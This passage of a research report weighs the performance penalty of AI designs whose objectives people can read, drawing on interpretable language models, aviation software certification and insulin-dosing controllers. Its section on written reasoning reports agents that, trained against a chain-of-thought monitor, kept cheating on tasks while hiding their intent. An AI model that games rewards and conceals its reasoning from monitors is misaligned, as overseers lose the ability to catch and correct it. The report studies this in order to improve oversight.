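FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a median forecast of May 2028 for AMI Labs' first public release. It puts the chance that a world model will beat frontier language models on a real benchmark by 2028 at 15%. Investors have bet heavily on planning with world models, but they have no general-purpose results to go on yet.

### Weight-sparse language models

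Researchers have also tried to make language models themselves easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Each neuron connects to only a few others, so a researcher can trace how the model reaches an answer.

One of these models had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list was nested. The researchers found that it estimated the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They worked out that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close such lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading the model exposed the fault before testing did, much as Knox and colleagues found faults in driving rewards by arithmetic. But the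 researchers had read only the mechanism for one small task, and these models have no separate part that records the whole system's objective.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the extra training compute alone would put such a model 14 to 21 months behind. Its developer would also need the extra compute for every answer the model gave, however long the developer waited.

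Part of this penalty comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the non-zero weights in a sparse model are scattered. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of the lost speed, but they conclude that sparse models cannot match the hardware efficiency of ordinary models and are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

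A cheaper option is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a learned translation between them. Customers would use the ordinary model, and researchers would study the sparse one. In an early experiment, editing the sparse model's record of a quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose a different closing mark. With this approach, developers would pay for extra development instead of accepting a performance penalty, but any explanation of the ordinary model would only be as good as the translation.

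### Concept-bottleneck language models

A concept-bottleneck model makes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can name. The largest example here is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built and described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

An ordinary language model converts its internal state directly into a score for each possible next token. Steerling first breaks that state into a sum of up to 32 concepts from a labelled library of about 33,000, up to 128 unlabelled concepts that it discovered in training, and an unexplained remainder. Each token's score is exactly the total of these parts' contributions. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is writing, without retraining it. For example, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" lowers the scores of words related to publishing.

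This works somewhat like changing a weight in a cost function, except that the concepts describe what a text is about, and no planner uses them to compare outcomes. Suppressing a concept such as "deception" might stop a model from writing about deception without making it more honest.

The model is also less readable than it first appears. The concept layer supplies 88% of the score contributions, but that figure includes unlabelled concepts. When Madsen and colleagues removed the unexplained remainder in a smaller test, performance fell so much that they kept the remainder.

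Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, 11% below the average of six open models of similar size and 23% below the best of them. After instruction training, it was 26% below the average of five rivals on a partly different set of tests. These gaps do not isolate the penalty from using concepts, because the rivals used 2 to 16 times as much training compute and Steerling's training data contained relatively little mathematics and code. Steerling also generates text by filling in masked words, while most of its rivals generate it from left to right.

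Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison at smaller scales by training models with and without the concept layer. They describe the penalty as a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, which determine how quickly performance improves with compute. But a difference in exponents makes the compute ratio between the two designs change as they grow, so the compute penalty isn't fixed. Taken literally, the fits even show the concept models improving faster, which the researchers attribute to a handicap in the smallest models, where the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of all parameters. The comparison is decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly over this range, but it doesn't yield a reliable multiple.

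Earlier concept-bottleneck models showed almost no loss in performance. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reported a model that matched the accuracy of an ordinary one. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) trained models with more than 700 concepts and up to 3 billion parameters, which predicted protein sequences about as well as ordinary models. A fixed list of concepts probably works best in a narrow field like protein design. A bottleneck may discard useful information that its concepts don't capture, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and an incomplete cost function has the same weakness.

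### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test, a person or another model can catch it. The text can reveal a goal but does not set it, so deleting the sentence about cheating would leave the network's tendency to cheat in place.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether people can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on both. The researchers say their method measures how models reason by default, and that developers need other tests for models that try to hide something.

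Keeping a model's reasoning readable can reduce performance because it limits how developers train the model. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers rewarded agents for reasoning that a monitor approved of. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better aligned. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but hid their intentions. The researchers concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training hard on the reasoning.

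In December 2025, OpenAI researchers applied the term to another trade-off. A developer can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, which leaves more reasoning to inspect but can use more compute. The compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the multiple is approximately

k = (size of small model ÷ size of large model) × (tokens from small model ÷ tokens from large model).

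Suppose the smaller model is a quarter of the size and has to write six times as many tokens to do equally well. It would need 1.5 times the compute, a 50% tax by Leike's measure. If it needed only four times as many tokens, the tax would be zero.

Making a model more capable can also make its reasoning harder to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with a longer context may reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improves performance, and that reasoning is consistently harder to monitor on harder tasks. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that helped monitors predict models' safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, so developers can train for readability deliberately.

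OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It promises to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, which it is free to change. Outsiders depend on such results because a developer could make a model's reasoning less readable to improve performance without announcing it.

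### What the figures can bound

| Design | What people can read or edit | Performance against ordinary rivals | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Goal photograph | Pick-and-place: 80% (cup) and 65% (box), against 15% and 10% | 16 seconds per movement, about 64 times too slow for its video rate |
| Hierarchical planner | Goal photograph and decoded intermediate goals | Pick-and-place: 70% (cup) and 60% (box), against 68% and 36% | Up to 3 times less than single-level planning |
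| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Goal photograph | Pick-and-place: 27%, against 53% | Several seconds per plan |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Mechanisms for small tasks | Comparable | 100–1,000 times as much |
| Steerling-8B | Labelled concepts | 11% below the average of six rivals | Rivals used 2–16 times as much; own penalty unknown |
| Small model that thinks for longer | Written reasoning | Equal by assumption | 1.5 times as much in the invented example |

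The weight-sparse figure is probably too high for an inspectable-objective design, which needs a readable goal but can leave most of its other weights unreadable. The figure for Steerling's concept layer is probably too low, because that layer does not make the goal readable. The multiple could therefore lie almost anywhere between slightly above 1 and several hundred. Customers might hardly notice a penalty at the low end, but one at the high end would make the design too expensive for any ordinary market.

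The robot results don't narrow this range much. They suggest that a planner with a separate goal can match learned policies on some tasks, but a photograph is enough to specify those tasks. A general-purpose assistant would need both a world model that covers software, offices and people, and a cost function for requests such as "negotiate a fair contract". Nobody has tested how much performance such a design would lose.

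### Why small tests may mislead

Tests on small models can overstate the penalty. Steerling's concept layer takes up 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of an 8-billion-parameter one, and would take up less than 1% of a frontier model. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret. No RoboJEPA model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations could push an object towards a target in simulation, so anyone who had tested only smaller models would have concluded that the approach couldn't do it.

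Small tests can also miss problems that appear at full scale. In a trial with 1 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues found a slight advantage in masking more of the text as training went on. At full scale, the same schedule contributed to Steerling losing about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to overlap late in training, which had not happened in the small trials. Further training repaired much of the damage. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they warn that the complex behaviour of more capable models may have no simple description.

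Long tasks are also difficult for planners because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. In a simulated pushing task from the hierarchical planning paper, a single-level planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17% when the goal was three times as many steps away. That erased its lead over the best learned policy, which scored 20% at the longer distance. Planning at two levels raised the planner's score there to 61%, recovering most of the loss. Frontier models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and nobody has shown that two or more levels of planning would be enough for work of that length.

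## Why did aviation keep verifiable designs, and what did it pay for them?

No rule requires developers to build general-purpose AI that people can inspect, and the performance penalty for doing so is still mostly guesswork. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have had to show regulators for decades why each piece of flight-critical software is there and that it does its job. This requirement kept simple, checkable designs in use when faster or more flexible ones existed, and in one case engineers measured the difference.

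### DO-178 and traceability

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178. The RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, maintains it. DO-178 is guidance in principle, but Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that the industry treated it as a requirement because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted alternative ways of showing safety but had never defined any. The European regulator, EASA, accepts the same standard under another name.

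DO-178 grades software from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have. A failure of level A software, which includes flight controls, could destroy the aircraft. A level C failure would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and a level E failure would have no effect on safety.

At that level, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the source code that implements it, and every piece of source code back to a requirement. They must also account for the object code, the machine instructions that the processor runs. An instruction that doesn't trace to any requirement might do something nobody intended, and a test based on the requirements would probably miss it.

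Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels down, and one with only the lever pulled. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

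This method gives almost no information about a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because nearly every neuron takes part in every answer. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

DO-178 favours designs whose behaviour engineers can derive from written requirements. This class is wider than inspectable-objective designs, because DO-178 does not require a readable objective and much flight software has no planner or cost function. What aviation gave up by staying within this class is therefore only indirect evidence about inspectable-objective designs, except in collision avoidance, where engineers did write a cost function.

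### Why Airbus switched off compiler optimisation

Since the A320, computers have carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces of Airbus airliners. Engineers draw most of the control software as diagrams built from standard symbols, such as additions, filters and delays. A code generator turns the diagrams into C code, which a compiler translates into object code.

Airbus bought its compiler from another company and did not know its inner workings well enough to prove it trustworthy, so it had to check the compiler's output. Checking all of it would have been too slow and expensive, according to Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*. Airbus therefore switched off the compiler's optimisations. Without them, the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers test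 those patterns once and confirm that every symbol in the finished program matches one of them.

The fixed patterns slow the program with unnecessary loads and stores. To add two numbers, the unoptimised code loads the first from memory, loads the second, adds them and stores the result. If the previous step has just computed both numbers and the next step needs the sum, an optimising compiler can keep all three numbers in the processor, so only the addition remains. But the instructions for a symbol then depend on the symbols around it, so engineers no longer have a short list of patterns to test.

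DO-178 allowed manufacturers to use compiler optimisation if they proved the compiler trustworthy or tested the optimised code thoroughly enough. Airbus chose slower, unoptimised code because that was the simplest way to produce the evidence. A rule that is neutral about design can therefore strongly favour one design if the evidence for the others is too hard to produce.

CompCert offered another way to produce the evidence. Its developers produced a computer-checked proof that the object code performs the same input and output operations as the source program, in the same order and with the same values. Airbus engineers and CompCert's lead developer tried it on a prototype of about 2,500 files. They compared worst-case execution times, which are calculated upper limits on how long the software can take. These limits matter because every control task must finish within its time slot.

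| Compiler | Worst-case time | Code size |
|---|---|---|
| Usual compiler, optimisation off | Baseline | Baseline |
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised | −18.4% | −38.2% |

A later trial used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues found that CompCert reduced the worst-case running time by 10.6% per task on average and the code size by 13.8%. Running time fell by 12.6% for diagrams with mid-range run times but by only 3.8% for the slowest, because many of the slowest spend their time exchanging data with other hardware, which no compiler can speed up.

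If optimisation cuts the time by 18.4%, as in the first trial, unoptimised code takes 1 ÷ 0.816 = 1.23 times as long as it needs to. By Leike's measure, the full penalty is therefore an estimated 23% performance tax, more than twice the level he thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. CompCert would have reduced it to about 8% without any change to the rule, because its proof provides the assurance that the fixed patterns used to provide.

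This penalty doesn't change how the aircraft flies as long as every task finishes on time, but it uses computing capacity, which limits how much software Airbus can run on a given processor. The compiler figures also leave out the effect of processor choice. The trials used a single-core processor much simpler than modern chips, and the engineers say verifiability is the most important constraint on that choice for their purposes.

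Neither trial led directly to a change in practice. When the second one ended, Airbus was still developing a verification strategy at least as safe as its old one, and it was not settled how DO-178 applied to a compiler with a mathematical proof.

### Fixed gains and controllers that learn

Certification has also kept aircraft from using controllers that learn in flight. An ordinary flight controller compares what the aircraft is doing with what the pilot wants, then moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain determines how far they move for a given difference. No single gain suits every condition, because at twice the speed the same elevator movement produces roughly four times the force.

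The usual solution is gain scheduling, which Lavretsky (2026) describes in *Control of Flight*, a Boeing presentation. Engineers choose a dense set of flight conditions, write a simplified model of the aircraft around each, design a controller for each model, and interpolate between the controllers.

In an invented example, the elevator moves 2° per degree of pitch error at 250 knots and 0.5° at 500 knots. At 375 knots, halfway between, interpolation gives 1.25°. But if the elevator's force grows with the square of speed, the right figure is 0.89°, so the engineers need to add an entry to the gain schedule between those two speeds. Rushby writes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that an aircraft often has as many as 30 gain schedules, each of which has to be certified.

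People can read such a table and test every entry in the conditions it is meant for. But the table covers only conditions that somebody foresaw, and engineers cannot list every way a wing might be damaged or a control surface might jam. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during flight, so it could in principle keep a damaged aircraft flyable. NASA tested neural-network controllers of this kind on a heavily modified F-15.

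In 2008, Jacklin reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil use. Such a controller can rescue a damaged aircraft, but a fault in its software can make a healthy one unflyable. Jacklin reviewed 25 groups of DO-178 guidelines and judged six to be harder for adaptive software to meet, including those on requirements, performance standards and test cases, but not those on tracing the code. The difficulty arose because engineers could not specify precisely in advance how a controller should respond to situations they had not foreseen.

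Learning in flight can also reduce performance. If the controller's gains change too quickly, the aircraft may oscillate around its intended path. When the controller is working well, its errors become so small that it starts to learn from sensor noise. Engineers can add small disturbances to keep it learning properly, but these make the aircraft fly less steadily.

Eight years later, civil aviation still had not used adaptive systems, according to *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the FAA. More recent evidence is indirect but suggests that little has changed. The FAA plans to begin with networks that stay fixed after training. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report from June 2026, still recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes,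 including for autonomous flight control.

This penalty is harder to measure than the slowdown in Airbus's code. It is the number of accidents an adaptive controller might have prevented minus the number it might have caused, and too few aircraft have flown with adaptive controllers to estimate either number.

### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

Collision avoidance is aviation's clearest example of an inspectable-objective design, and the readable objective improved performance there. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb, descend or level off. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a large collection of hand-written rules. People can read these rules, but changing them is hard because they depend on one another and on the sensors. Version 7.1 made only a few changes, yet it took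 nearly six years to develop and validate.

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory replaced the rules with a table that a computer calculates from a cost function.

The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the penalty for each step. In ACAS X, a situation describes where the two aircraft are and how they are moving. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilot, including no instruction. The probabilities allow for slow pilots and unexpected manoeuvres. The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet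 vertically and 500 feet horizontally. There are smaller penalties for starting an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

The expected cost J of a situation s, assuming the best action a at every step, is

J(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)],

where P is the probability of moving to the next situation s′. A technique called dynamic programming can solve this by working backwards, so that the computer already knows the cost of the later situations when it reaches the earlier ones.

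The following numbers are invented. A near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000. If the system alerts now, the chance of a near-collision is 1%. If it waits a few seconds, there is a 50% chance that the other aircraft turns away and nothing more happens. If the other aircraft doesn't turn away, the chance of a near-collision is 5% with an alert at that point and 50% without one.

| Choice | Expected cost if an alert costs 10 | Expected cost if an alert costs 40 |
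|---|---|---|
| Later, still on course: alert | 10 + 50 = **60** | 40 + 50 = **90** |
| Later, still on course: stay silent | 500 | 500 |
| Now: alert | 10 + 10 = **20** | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Now: wait | 50% × 60 = 30 | 50% × 90 = **45** |

With the lower alert penalty, the system warns the pilot immediately, while with the higher one it waits in case the danger passes. The behavior changes at a penalty of 30, which an engineer can calculate before any aircraft flies.

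The aircraft carries only the finished table and looks up an action every second. Like a trained network, ACAS X uses its written objective only during development. But dynamic programming finds the best action under that objective for every situation in the model, so the table cannot have learned a different goal that merely fitted the training examples, as the CoinRun agent did. If the table's advice is bad, engineers can look for the fault in the objective, the encounter model, the approximations in the calculation or the sensor data.

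### Nine revisions in fifteen months

The Lincoln Laboratory team tuned the costs repeatedly. It simulated each version on millions of encounters generated from US radar data and on more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters, then compared the results with those of TCAS. It listed the weak points, found the cost terms responsible, changed them and recalculated the table.

The first version shows why the loop was necessary. It was safer than TCAS but reversed its instructions nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter, its instructions changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal. They also penalized alerts more the further they departed from what the pilot was already doing, which replaced many instructions to climb or descend with instructions to level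 off.

After nine revisions in fifteen months, the results were as follows.

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near-collision | −59% |
| Near-collisions that the system itself causes | −50% |
| All alerts | −59% or −50% |
| Disruptive alerts (climb or descend) | −28% |
| Reversals | −65% or −68% |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% |
| Alerts that later strengthen | +6% |

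The first row compares risk ratios, where a risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio fell from 3.60% for TCAS to 1.48% for ACAS X. One paper gives both figures for alerts, 59% in its abstract and summary table and 50% in its discussion of the results. The figures for reversals differ in a similar way.

Holland and colleagues evaluated their own system in simulation, partly on the same recorded encounters they had used to tune it. The comparison of development times also overstates ACAS X's advantage, because the six years for TCAS 7.1 included validation, whereas the fifteen months for ACAS X produced a prototype for a flight test, with international standards and certification still to come. But TCAS and ACAS X received identical encounters and the same sensor information, so a large part of the improvement probably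 comes from the better decision method.

ACAS X beat hand-written rules, which were also readable, so the results provide little evidence about how a readable objective compares with a learned policy such as an end-to-end network. They show that a cost function can be easier to maintain than rules. The task suits this approach unusually well because engineers can measure nearly everything that matters about an alert: whether the aircraft come too close, how often the pilot hears a warning, and how far the instruction departs from the current path.

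### Why aviation could bear the penalty

An airline can't choose a faster but uncertified flight controller, because regulators would not let the aircraft carry passengers. Airbus's code may take 23% longer to run than it needs to, but the company loses no sales to a manufacturer that skipped certification. In the break-even formula, an unapprovable design has an infinite certification cost, so the approved design can bear any performance penalty as long as airlines still want the aircraft.

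Manufacturers still compete to satisfy the rule more cheaply. If another company could certify optimised code, it could run more functions on the same computer, so Airbus has a reason to test tools like CompCert even though nobody can undercut it with unverified software.

The structure of the market also helps aviation keep verifiable designs. Aircraft sell in small numbers, so savings on certification matter more per aircraft than they would in a mass market. Airbus and Boeing build most large airliners, and airlines cannot switch between them as easily as software developers switch between language models. The flight computer is also a tiny part of what an airline pays for, so a somewhat slower one matters little.

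Adaptive controllers have spread further where civil certification does not apply. Wilkinson and colleagues write that engineers have used adaptive systems effectively in missile guidance and industrial plants. Lavretsky lists one method of adding adaptive control to a conventional controller as flight-proven Boeing technology. The method grew out of a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. This suggests that certification, more than poor performance, has kept such controllers off airliners. The comparison is imperfect because military users tolerate more failures in restricted airspace and have a greater need for controllers that keep working after damage.

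### A standard for machine learning

Aviation is now preparing to certify some systems that DO-178 cannot handle. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has been working on a standard for them, ED-324/ARP6983. Progress has been slow. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

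The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, which excludes any controller that learns in flight. Developers must first assess what a failure could do, and they can use the standard only if the result is level C or lower. This excludes flight controls, which fall under the more severe levels A and B.

For the systems it does cover, the draft largely replaces the tracing of code with evidence about data and training. Developers have to:

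- write requirements for the machine-learning part of the system, including its performance;
- show that the data are correct, complete and representative, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing;
- document how they built and trained the model, and verify it against the requirements;
- show that the model still performs as it did in training once it runs on the aircraft's own hardware.

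None of this requires an objective that people can read. EASA's guidance asks for explanations that let engineers and pilots understand a system's outputs, and a readable design may make those explanations easier to supply. But where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures instead of rejecting the model.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different concern about the draft standard, which it thinks concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the inputs it may receive. Those measurements would be possible for both a readable planner and a neural network.

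One early project suggests that neural networks may replace conventional algorithms at the lower levels of certified aviation software. Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, developed a tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It used a compact neural network because the conventional algorithm needed much more computation. The tool is level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The reason for the switch, saving computing power, would apply in any market.

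Regulators are also considering more ambitious systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and, as of September 2026, had not responded to the public comments. In June 2026, it extended its separate guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, which might operate with no human present. EASA still accepts no machine learning in components at level A or B, and the standards committee has not agreed on how to certify it at those levels. In June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

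## Did medical-device regulation keep inspectable designs in use?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not exclude machine learning from the most critical systems, as European aviation does, and by September 2026 its list of authorised devices that use AI had more than 1,600 entries. Yet the commercial systems that dose insulin automatically still rely mainly on formulas that their engineers can read. These systems are a good test of whether regulation keeps inspectable designs in use, because they act on a patient every few minutes without waiting for a doctor's approval.

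### How an insulin controller chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin and must take it as a drug to keep their blood glucose from rising. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizures and loss of consciousness. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose about every five minutes, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. The pump has a preset basal rate, a steady background supply that the controller adjusts up or down.

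Commercial systems use three kinds of controller, according to the review *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*. A PID controller reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how that gap has built up over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Fuzzy-logic controllers imitate the decisions a diabetes clinician would make. Model-predictive controllers forecast glucose under different doses and pick the doses that score best on an objective, which makes them inspectable-objective designs. A PID controller also has a readable target, but it doesn't compare plans. It can respond only after glucose has moved, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*.

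*Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) gives the full cost function of a model-predictive controller. Every five minutes, the controller forecasts glucose for the next 45 minutes and plans insulin doses for the next 25. The cost function adds up penalties for glucose outside a target zone, rapidly rising glucose, and doses that depart from the basal rate. Doses above the basal rate have a weight of 6,500 and doses below it have a weight of 100, because low glucose is the greater clinical risk. The pump delivers the first planned dose, and the controller repeats the calculation with the next reading.

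The following invented example simplifies this to one forecast and one dose. Glucose is 170 mg/dL and would stay there at the basal rate. The upper limit of the target zone is 110 mg/dL, and each extra unit of insulin lowers the forecast by 40 mg/dL. The penalties are squared, as in the published formula.

| Extra insulin | Forecast | Penalty for high glucose | Penalty for extra insulin | Cost, weight 6,500 | Cost, weight 3,250 |
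|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 60² = 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 0.3 units | 158 | 48² = 2,304 | 585 | **2,889** | 2,597 |
| 0.6 units | 146 | 36² = 1,296 | 2,340 | 3,636 | **2,466** |

The controller gives 0.3 extra units with the published weight and 0.6 if an engineer halves it.

A separate safety limit caps the dose regardless of the cost function. Insulin keeps working for hours, so repeated doses can add up to an overdose. The limit is the amount of insulin needed to bring glucose down to a reference level, minus what is still active in the body. With a reference level of 110, the patient in the example needs 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 units. If 1.4 units are still active, the controller may add only 0.1 to the basal rate, instead of the 0.3 it would add based on the cost function alone. Other systems have similar limits. The protocol for a British trial, *Assessing the efficacy, safety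 and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, describes rules that cap the infusion rate and stop insulin when glucose is at or below 77 mg/dL or falling quickly.

### Changing the objective for pregnancy and exercise

Because the objective is separate, engineers can adapt the controller to new patients by changing a few numbers. Doctors recommend a glucose range of 63–140 mg/dL in pregnancy instead of the usual 70–180. Ozaslan and colleagues lowered the controller's target zone to 80–110 by day and 80–100 at night, and strengthened its response to meals and high glucose. In simulations of ten adults in 13 scenarios, average time in the pregnancy range rose from 70.6% to 80.8%.

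Time below the range also rose, from 0.5% to 3.5%. Ozaslan and colleagues report that the increase was not statistically significant, but it brought the average close to the recommended limit of 4%. An engineer could have predicted the direction of the change from the new target zone.

Patients can change part of the objective themselves. *Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise* (Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues, 2019) tested a controller that minimises both the gap between a set point and the glucose it predicts over the next hour, and departures from the basal rate. Exercise lowers glucose, so 90 minutes before twelve adults exercised, the researchers raised the set point from 130 to 150 mg/dL. None of the adults had low glucose that night. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that the adjustment was workable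 but not whether it was better than the alternatives.

Companies keep the details of their commercial algorithms secret. Their engineers can read the objective, but patients and doctors see only the settings on the screen.

### Approval part by part

Until 2019, the FDA reviewed an insulin pump either on its own or as part of one predefined system. It put those systems in class III, the highest-risk class, so a company with a better controller had to win approval for a whole system. In 2019, the FDA created a separate device type for pumps that can take commands from other companies' controllers. Sensors and controllers now have their own device types too, and all three types are in class II, for moderate risk.

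The FDA created the controller class in December 2019 when it authorised Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, five months after receiving the application. Later controllers can use a quicker route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Medtronic used this route for its SmartGuard controller, with Control-IQ as the comparison, according to Innolitics, which collects such decisions. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm as a controller in its own right, just under six months after receiving the application.

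Separate classes lower the certification cost C in the break-even formula, because a company can replace its controller without seeking approval for the sensor and pump again. But the saving applies to any controller that takes in glucose readings and sends out doses, whether it uses a neural network or a cost function.

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires a controller's maker to provide clinical data from the people who will use the device, evidence that they can operate it safely, and a way to keep treatment safe if the sensor or pump loses contact. The maker must also trace every hazard to a measure that controls it and show that the measure works in the finished device. The order doesn't mention cost functions or favour any type of algorithm.

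The FDA's tracing starts with hazards, such as an overdose, whereas DO-178 traces code. A company can address the overdose hazard with a dose cap and test results, without explaining any of the model's weights.

Controllers must also keep a log of their commands, alarms and malfunctions, partly so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. The log would show that a controller ordered two units of insulin at 3:05, but not why. If the company also has the glucose readings, it can rerun a readable controller and see which term produced the dose. That makes investigations easier, but the FDA doesn't require controllers to be readable.

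Dividing the system into parts probably lowers performance only slightly here, because a glucose sensor mainly passes on one number. The sensor can't detect a meal before glucose rises, but neither could a neural network using the same readings.

### A neural network that copies the controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia, whose earlier work led to Control-IQ, have compared a readable controller with a neural network in patients. In "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas", Boris Kovatchev and colleagues trained the network to imitate the controller, an experimental model-predictive design. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours in a hotel, keeping to their daily routines as far as possible. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial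 Pancreas (NAP)*, gives 18 hours. It also shows that the order was random and that participants and staff knew which system was in use.

Glucose was in the target range 87% of the time with the original controller and 86% with the network, a difference of 12 minutes in 20 hours. The network needed about one-sixth as much computation as the controller.

Measured by time in range, the readable controller's performance penalty is about −1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size. Leike measures the tax in computation, which puts it at 500% for the readable controller, but a patient pays for time in range and never sees the computation. The extra computation matters mainly if the controller can't run on a small, battery-powered pump. The Omnipod 5, the commercial successor to the system Forlenza and colleagues tested, runs its algorithm on the pump itself, so at least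 one controller of this kind can.

The trial doesn't show whether a learned controller could outperform a readable one, because this network was trained to copy. Finding out would require training a network on patients' outcomes and then testing it in people. So far, some researchers have tried this approach in simulation. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a network that chooses doses from the past hour of glucose readings alone. Its doses didn't always follow the readings in an obvious way, and the researchers added a safety mechanism to keep the doses within bounds.

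The Virginia group has since tested its approach in patients' homes. In a pilot study, six adults spent a week on their usual commercial systems and a week on AIDANET, which also replaces a model-predictive controller with a network. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, the network took up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Participants' glucose was in range 67.7% of the time when they didn't tell the system about meals, and 70.5% when they used a simplified meal button. These figures aren't comparable with the hotel trial's, because the conditions at home were much harder.

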